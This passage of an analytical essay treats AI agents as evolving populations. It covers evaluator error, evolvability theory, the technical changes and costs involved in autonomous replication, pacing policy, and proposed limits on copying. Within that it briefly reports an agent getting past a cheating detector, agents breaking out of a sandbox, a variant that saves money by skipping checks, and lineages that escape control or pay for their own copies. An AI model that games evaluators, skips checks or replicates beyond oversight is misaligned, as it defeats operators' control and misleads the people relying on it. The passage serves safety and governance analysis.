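Suppose the best behaviour is to choose A 80% of the time, but the evaluator rewards choosing it 70% of the time. The agents start at 50% and, with four variants per generation, approach 70% at a rate of 4.6, the same rate at which they would have approached 80%. They keep improving by the evaluator's measure, but their true growth regret falls from 0.193 to 0.026 and stays there. Making more variants gets them to 70% sooner but doesn't reduce the remaining regret.

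Selection can correct the error because the lineage that chooses A 80% of the time still grows faster, but its advantage is now only 0.026 per generation. If it starts as one in 10,000 of the population, it needs about 360 generations to become common, and then about 90 more to cut the population's regret to 1%.

Small errors in the evaluator last longest. With a larger error, such as rewarding choosing A only 30% of the time, the agents would have ended up worse than they started, with a regret of 0.534, but the fit lineage would have become common in about 17 generations.

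This correction works only if some lineage keeps the best behaviour without following the evaluator and real outcomes decide which agents reproduce. AI developers may not meet these conditions. If a laboratory uses one benchmark both to improve its agents and to choose which ones to copy, nothing outside the benchmark corrects the benchmark's mistakes. Lo and Zhao's example of a faulty evaluator is the cheating detector that an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got past.

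They also treat the environment's target as the right one. For AI systems that spread in the open, the evaluator might instead reward what people want, while the environment rewards whatever gets copied. Under the same mathematics, most agents would quickly learn to do what people want, but a lineage that ignored the evaluator and behaved in whatever way spread best would slowly replace them. This is close to Müller and colleagues' worry about ecosystem scenarios, and it suggests that good behaviour in the first few generations would be weak evidence of good behaviour later.

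### How much depends on the assumptions

The large advantage of agent-directed evolution comes partly from assuming that every variant moves in the right direction. Real changes often don't; AIDE², for example, kept only seven of the 99 rewrites in its main run. If 7% of variants moved in the right direction and the evaluator rejected all the others, four variants on the easiest problem would raise the rate from 0.446 to about 1.0 instead of 4.6, and cutting regret to 1% would take about five generations. The lead over plain learning would shrink from tenfold to about twofold.

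In the model, *the evaluator never picks the wrong variant* unless its target is wrong. A real evaluator has to rely on tests, whose results are affected by chance. If one agent can solve 50% of all tasks and another 52%, the evaluator would have to try each on about 5,000 tasks for the real difference to be twice the typical chance error. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested even its strongest agents on at most 200. With so few tests, the highest-scoring of many variants is often a lucky one.

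Lo and Zhao state that the model has no mutation. This makes selection look weaker than it is in nature, where mutation could produce the best behaviour even if nobody had it at first. However, the model also gives selection an advantage, because one lineage is perfectly adapted to the new environment from the start.

*Every generation counts the same*, whatever happens in it. This is reasonable when agents can test all their variants at once and only speed matters. If each variant takes as long as a generation of learning and the agent tests four of them one after another, the generation takes five times as long as it would with learning alone. The rate per unit of time is then about 0.92, roughly twice that of learning alone. If each variant takes more than about 2.3 times as long as the learning, making four per generation is slower than making none. The comparison with selection is harder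 still, because a generation could be a months-long training run in one case and copying a file in another.

The values of λ, ρ and n also stay fixed, so agents never get better at learning or searching. The model therefore leaves out the feedback that makes recursive self-improvement worrying, which Lo and Zhao acknowledge could speed up adaptation further. Their formulas show how the factors in adaptation combine, but the tenfold lead in the example is not a forecast for real AI systems.

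### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

The target in Lo and Zhao's model is a single number, and every step brings agents closer to it. More complicated skills may have no such path of small improvements. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which skills Darwinian evolution can acquire with a realistic population in a realistic number of generations. He had earlier proposed a standard mathematical model of learning from examples. In his theory, evolvability is a property of a class of target functions, whereas for Wagner and Altenberg it is a property of whatever is evolving.

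An organism in the theory faces n conditions, each of which is on or off, such as whether each of n proteins is present. An ideal function gives the best response, yes or no, to every combination of conditions. In each generation:

1. The current version of the organism produces a limited number of mutants.
2. Each mutant meets a sample of situations, gaining a point for every right response and losing one for every wrong response.
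3. A mutant is beneficial if its average score beats the current version's by at least a set margin, and neutral if the two scores are within that margin.
4. One of the beneficial mutants, chosen at random, becomes the next version. If there are none, a neutral one does.

A class of functions is evolvable if this process almost always gets as close as desired to any function in the class, from any starting point, using reasonable resources. This means that the population size, the number of generations and the amount of computation grow like n² or n³, for example, rather than doubling with every added condition.

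Rules that require several conditions at once are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally likely. Suppose the ideal rule is to respond when conditions 1 and 4 are both on, and the current version responds whenever condition 1 is on. It is right three-quarters of the time, so its average score is 0.5, counting 1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. A mutant that also requires condition 4 scores 1, while a mutant that also requires condition 2 still scores 0.5. Selection therefore favors the mutant with the ideal rule.

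Valiant proved that the number of generations needed for such rules grows no faster than n × log(n/ε), where n is the number of conditions and ε is how far the final score may fall short of perfect. For 100 conditions and an ε of 0.05, that is about 760, ignoring a constant factor. "Reasonable" growth can still produce large numbers. In Valiant's proof, each mutant has a number of experiences that grows like (n/ε)⁶, which is a trillion for 10 conditions and an ε of 0.1, though fewer might be enough.

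Parity functions are not evolvable in the same setting. A parity function responds if an odd number of the conditions in some hidden set are on. A parity rule based on the wrong set is right exactly half the time, even if the set is wrong by only one condition, so its score doesn't show how close it is to the right set. With 20 conditions, there are more than a million possible sets. Valiant's result holds however the organism represents its rules, and it doesn't rely on any unproven assumption about what computers can do.

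Yet parity is easy to learn from individual examples. Each example gives an equation, because it shows whether an odd or even number of the conditions in the hidden set were on. A learner with slightly more than 20 random examples can usually solve these equations and find the set. Gradient descent may still fail, because each of its updates averages over many examples.

Evolution is more limited because it uses only total scores. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) sets out a theorem about this limit that Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008. The theorem concerns a learner that never sees an example and can only propose functions and find out, approximately, how well each one agrees with the target on average. Feldman showed that such a learner can learn exactly those classes of functions that can evolve. Anything evolvable is therefore learnable, but some learnable classes,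 such as parity functions, are not evolvable. Feldman and Valiant described evolution as "nothing other than a constrained form of computational learning".

### What evolution can and cannot reach

The results are less encouraging when some combinations of conditions are more common than others. Feldman (2011), in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions*, proved that even rules requiring several conditions at once are not evolvable if the process has to work however common each combination is. Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, calls evolvability in Valiant's model "quite restricted".

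Better feedback can remove part of the restriction. These negative results assume that every response is either right or wrong. Feldman showed that the same rules can evolve under any frequencies if responses can take intermediate values and the penalty is the square of the error. He argues that intermediate values are often realistic, because a cell can make more or less of a protein. His result suggests that AI agents may evolve some skills when tests give partial credit that they would not evolve with pass-or-fail tests.

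Feldman's equivalence shows what is possible with suitable mutations, but natural mutations may be quite different. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* (2013) points out that his general construction needs complicated representations. It gives simpler mechanisms for functions that add up a few weighted inputs, and the number of generations these need doesn't depend on how many other inputs there are. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025), one of the few attempts to test the theory by simulation, describes much of the literature as theoretical.

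The theory also covers targets that keep moving, whereas Lo and Zhao's environment changes only once. In *Evolution with Drifting Targets*, Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan (2010) proved that, for a given distribution of situations, any class of functions that can evolve towards a fixed target can also follow one that changes slowly enough. For one kind of function, their method can follow a target that changes at a rate proportional to ε/n, where ε is the allowed error and n is the number of inputs. With a hundred times as many inputs, the target would have to change a hundred times more slowly.

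Valiant suggests that complex organisms evolved despite these restrictions by evolving in stages, which he calls "evolvable target pursuit". Simple functions evolve first because they are useful in themselves, and later functions use their outputs as inputs. In the Avida experiments, for example, EQU, a two-bit parity function applied to each pair of bits in turn, evolved only when simpler functions also earned processor time. Valiant adds that evolution in stages would tend to produce modular organisms, since each stage can add only a fairly simple part.

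These limits apply only when mutations don't depend on particular experiences. Edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine start from the record of a particular failed task, so they draw on information that Valiant's rules exclude. The system's agents might therefore acquire skills that blind mutation and selection could not produce, although the limits on learning from examples would still apply.

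## Technical changes needed to move from training to evolution

A company that wanted its AI agents to keep evolving without human decisions would have to make five changes to how it builds and runs them. Each change does little to produce evolution without the earlier ones.

### Five changes in order of dependence

| Change | Present state | What must be built | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
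| 1. Lasting state that copies inherit | Agents keep memories and skills, but new instances usually start from a standard version | A rule that starts each new instance from a particular parent's files | Memories contain users' private data |
| 2. A source of viable variation | Models can edit prompts and code, and about half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's children could still edit code | Routine editing of agents in use, with a check that each new version runs | An edit that helps with one task can harm others |
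| 3. Copying that success triggers | Programs do this in experiments, while in products people or demand set the number of instances | Software that starts more instances of the more successful variants | Companies want to approve what they release |
| 4. A limited resource that success earns | Operators pay for computing and decide who gets it | Accounts through which an agent's earnings pay for its copies | Someone has to own the account and answer for what the agent does |
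| 5. An evaluator and tasks that change with the population | Most benchmarks are fixed, though the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators between stages | Tests that change as agents improve | A changing test can drift away from what people want |

The software company in the earlier example copied the memories of its 100 invoice assistants every January. A real company would hesitate to do even this, because each memory contains one client's suppliers and prices. It would first have to separate general lessons from private facts.

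Automatic copying would need less new software. Cloud services already start extra copies of a program when demand rises and shut them down when it falls. Those copies are identical. If a service instead ran different versions of an assistant and copied whichever had the most work, some versions would spread without anyone choosing them.

The fourth change matters most for human control, because a lineage that pays for its own computing no longer needs an operator to fund it. Suppose each assistant earns $50 a day in fees and uses $40 of computing, and a new instance costs $300 to set up. An assistant can pay for a copy every 30 days, while a variant that uses only $30 of computing a day can do so every 15 days. If there are enough clients, after 60 days one original assistant has become four and one variant has become 16. The variant may use less computing because its code is better, or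 because it has stopped checking totals against the bank statement. Its account balance is the same in both cases until clients notice the errors and leave.

The fifth change keeps adaptation going after every assistant passes the test. An open market does this without anyone designing it, because clients' demands change and competitors improve.

Experiments already combine several of these changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine has the first three, and its agents compete to be selected as parents. But like Hintze's self-replicating language models, they depend on infrastructure that people provide. Moving such a system outside the lab would depend more on giving its agents accounts and permissions than on developing new technology.

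### What a generation of 100 variants costs

The estimates below assume that a data-centre processor costs $2 an hour. The Chinese company DeepSeek used that rate in a technical report, revised in February 2025, to calculate the cost of training its V3 model.

| Level | Example | Arithmetic | Cost of 100 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold code | Simple scaffold with short tests | 100 × 64 checks × $0.05 | $320 |
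| Scaffold code | Darwin Gödel Machine | 100 × $22,000 / 80 | $27,500 |
| Adapter | SEAL, learning one passage | 100 × 45 seconds × $2 an hour | $2.50 per processor used |
| Adapter | Eight hours of training each | 100 × 8 hours × $2 | $1,600, plus testing |
| Full retraining | Hintze's model with 0.6 billion weights | 100 × 48 hours × $2 | $9,600 |
| Full retraining | DeepSeek-V3 | 100 × 2.788 million hours × $2 | $558 million |

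The first row uses the workload of Darzi and colleagues, who evaluated each edit four times on each of 16 tasks, for a total of 64 checks. The price of five cents per check and the eight hours in the fourth row are assumptions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 covered editing and testing 80 agents. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the experiments that preceded the final run, so developing 100 such models from scratch would cost more.

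A laboratory can easily afford to evolve scaffolds. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents spend up to $23,000 a day. At that rate, what one researcher spends in a little over a day would pay for a generation of 100 Darwin Gödel Machine variants.

Retraining 100 large models costs about 20,000 times as much and is also slow. DeepSeek used 2,048 processors for about two months to train one model, so training 100 at once would take more than 200,000 processors. A laboratory with that many would probably rather train one much larger model.

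### Why scaffolds are likely to evolve first

Price alone is not a reason to change scaffolds rather than adapters. Training an adapter can cost less than testing a scaffold edit, and the agent needs much the same tests after either change.

Access is a more important difference. Anyone who can use a model can write a scaffold for it, even if its weights are secret, but making an adapter requires either the weights or a fine-tuning service. Many more people and programs can therefore produce variants of scaffolds than of adapters.

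Scaffolds also suit agents' existing skills. An agent that can fix bugs can read its own instructions, change a line and run the result, but it can't read a file of weights in the same way. Scaffold changes are also easy to reverse, as Ren and colleagues note, so a failed experiment does little harm.

However, the frozen model limits how much the members of a scaffold lineage can improve, and a company that serves the model can cut them off by closing their accounts. A lineage that ran an open model on its own or stolen computers would avoid being cut off this way.

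### Which changes developers want

Developers have commercial reasons to make the first two changes. Customers want assistants that remember their work, and automatic editing costs less than having engineers rewrite prompts. Developers who automate the editing are likely to automate the testing too, because nobody wants to check thousands of edits by hand.

Developers who already know which change would help have much less reason to maintain an evolving population. In the earlier example, a useful note took four years to spread from 10% to 90% of the invoice assistants through unequal copying. An engineer who knew that the note helped could have added it to all 100 memories in a minute. Such updates also remove differences between assistants, which leaves less variation for later selection. Evolution is more useful when nobody knows why one version does better than another.

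Variety also makes testing harder, because a company can run an expensive safety test once for a single model but may have to run it 100 times for 100 different agents. Giving agents control of money and computing adds the risk of large bills and legal liability. Most established companies would therefore want to control the third and fourth changes themselves.

Hobbyists, researchers or criminals may be the most likely to make those two changes, because they have fewer customers to lose. Competition could also push companies towards these changes, as Hendrycks expects. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that there is a commercial "race to the bottom", but argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition for staff and customers can also spread safe practices. Job candidates who turn down other companies can tell them which of Anthropic's practices attracted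 them, and those companies then become more interested in those practices.

### Shorter generations inside laboratories

AI laboratories already run a slow version of this cycle under human control. People choose which data, code and methods each new model inherits, and current models do a growing share of the work.

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

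These figures cover only the tasks that people gave to agents, so they don't mean that research now goes twice as fast. Research is also only part of the time between models. Suppose a laboratory spends 12 weeks on research and engineering, eight on training and four on testing. If agents took over 46% of the research and engineering and finished it instantly, the cycle would shrink from 24 weeks to about 18.5, or by 23%. If they did all of it instantly, training and testing would still take 12 weeks, and any further gains would have to come from speeding those up.

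Even so, OpenAI's chief scientist wants the industry to slow down voluntarily and supports mandatory safety rules, Kahn reported in September (*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). In November, Amodei proposed legislation to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

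Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026).

The wait sets a minimum time before a new model can contribute to its successor, but it doesn't stop research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds the wait to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

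Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability, so six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

Anthropic's commitment also doesn't cover new scaffolds for an older model, because it applies to each newly trained model that advances the frontier. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in two weeks without changing the underlying model, so a lineage of scaffolds could pass through many generations during a single wait.

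### Looking for an evolutionary loop in Codex

Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to the checks that developers already make. It would cover the whole agent as well as its model, and check for the five properties in their letter. OpenAI's Codex, an agent for coding and other office work, is a useful test case because *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, describes how people use it.

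| Property | Evidence in Codex |
|---|---|
| Creates new instances | More than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week, but this shows people running agents, not agents copying themselves |
| Something persists between instances | 26.6% of users use skills, which let them share instructions for complex workflows |
| Something varies it | Users can rewrite instructions, and agents of this kind can create and modify files |
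| Some pressure favours certain variants | Users presumably keep and share the skills that work best |
| Has access to an environment | Agents can use outside tools, inspect files and run commands |

Codex clearly has the last property and probably the middle three. The first is doubtful. An agent that can run commands might be able to start another agent, but the usage data don't show how often this happens or whether the second agent inherits anything.

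The skills are a better candidate for evolution than the agents. They meet Lewontin's conditions if users copy a skill, change it and share the new version, and if better versions are copied more often. This would be a breeder scenario with many users as the breeders.

A product could have all five properties on the checklist without having an evolutionary loop, because the parts might not affect one another. For instance, an agent might keep detailed memories and start new agents, but start them all with empty memories. The checklist also gives no numbers for these properties, so regulators would still lack a threshold.

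Researchers could use lineage records to check whether versions with a particular inherited trait leave more copies than other versions, which is the covariance in the Price equation. They could then run a trial in a sealed environment to see whether copying continues when people stop approving it. If 1,000 agents left alone for a month produce 50 working copies, and those produce two or three, the lineage is dying out. If the 1,000 agents instead produce 1,500 copies that go on to produce more, the population is growing without human approval, which is a serious problem for the operator.

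### Limits on copying and inheritance

Besides lineage records, which would also cover merged models, reward models and the settings under which agents run, Rana and Singh want release to depend on several conditions. Each has practical difficulties:

- *No acquiring cloud computers autonomously.* Coding agents have legitimate reasons to set up a cloud computer, for example to host a user's website. A cloud company would have to tell the website from a copy of the agent.
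- *No deploying themselves without supervision.* Supervision can become a formality. A person who approves 500 new instances in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each.
- *Signed and revocable variants.* A digital signature proves who issued a file, but it stops unsigned copies only on computers that check for it. Someone who has downloaded open weights can run them without checking.
- *Sandboxes and independent logs of risky actions.* Isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Logs help investigators afterwards, but they don't prevent an escape.
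- *Shutdown tests that developers specify in advance.* These would check that an agent still accepts correction in unfamiliar conditions. An agent that rewrites its memory every night may need a new test every morning.

A program can easily confirm that two files are identical, but lineage is harder to record because a program can't always tell whether one model descends from another, especially after merging or subliminal learning.

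Müller and colleagues propose broader limits in their abstract in The Living Library, including gating replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection so that it disfavours deception and loss of control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they want control over reproduction to be complete, because partial control favours whatever escapes it.

A simple calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose each escaped copy would make three more if nobody interfered. If defenders catch 90% of new copies before they reproduce, each copy leaves an average of 0.3 uncaught copies, and the lineage dies out after an average of about 1.4 uncaught copies, including the first. If defenders catch 70%, each copy leaves an average of 0.9, and the lineage still dies out, but after an average of ten. If a variant arises that defenders catch only 60% of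 the time, it leaves an average of 1.2, so its lineage can keep growing.

Müller and colleagues are therefore right that imperfect control can favour evasive variants. But stricter control also gives such variants fewer chances to arise, about seven times fewer in this example, so control can be well worth having even if it is incomplete.

Changing what selection favours is harder, because an evaluator can penalise only the deception it detects. Müller and colleagues also expect a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, so customers may leave the safest variants for less controllable ones.

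Since the five changes depend on one another, regulators could focus on the fourth. They could require a person or company to own every account that pays for an agent's computing, and to approve any spending on copies. Agents could still learn, remember and improve their scaffolds, but their earnings could no longer pay for copies automatically. The rule wouldn't stop an agent that copies itself onto computers it has broken into, because it doesn't pay for them.
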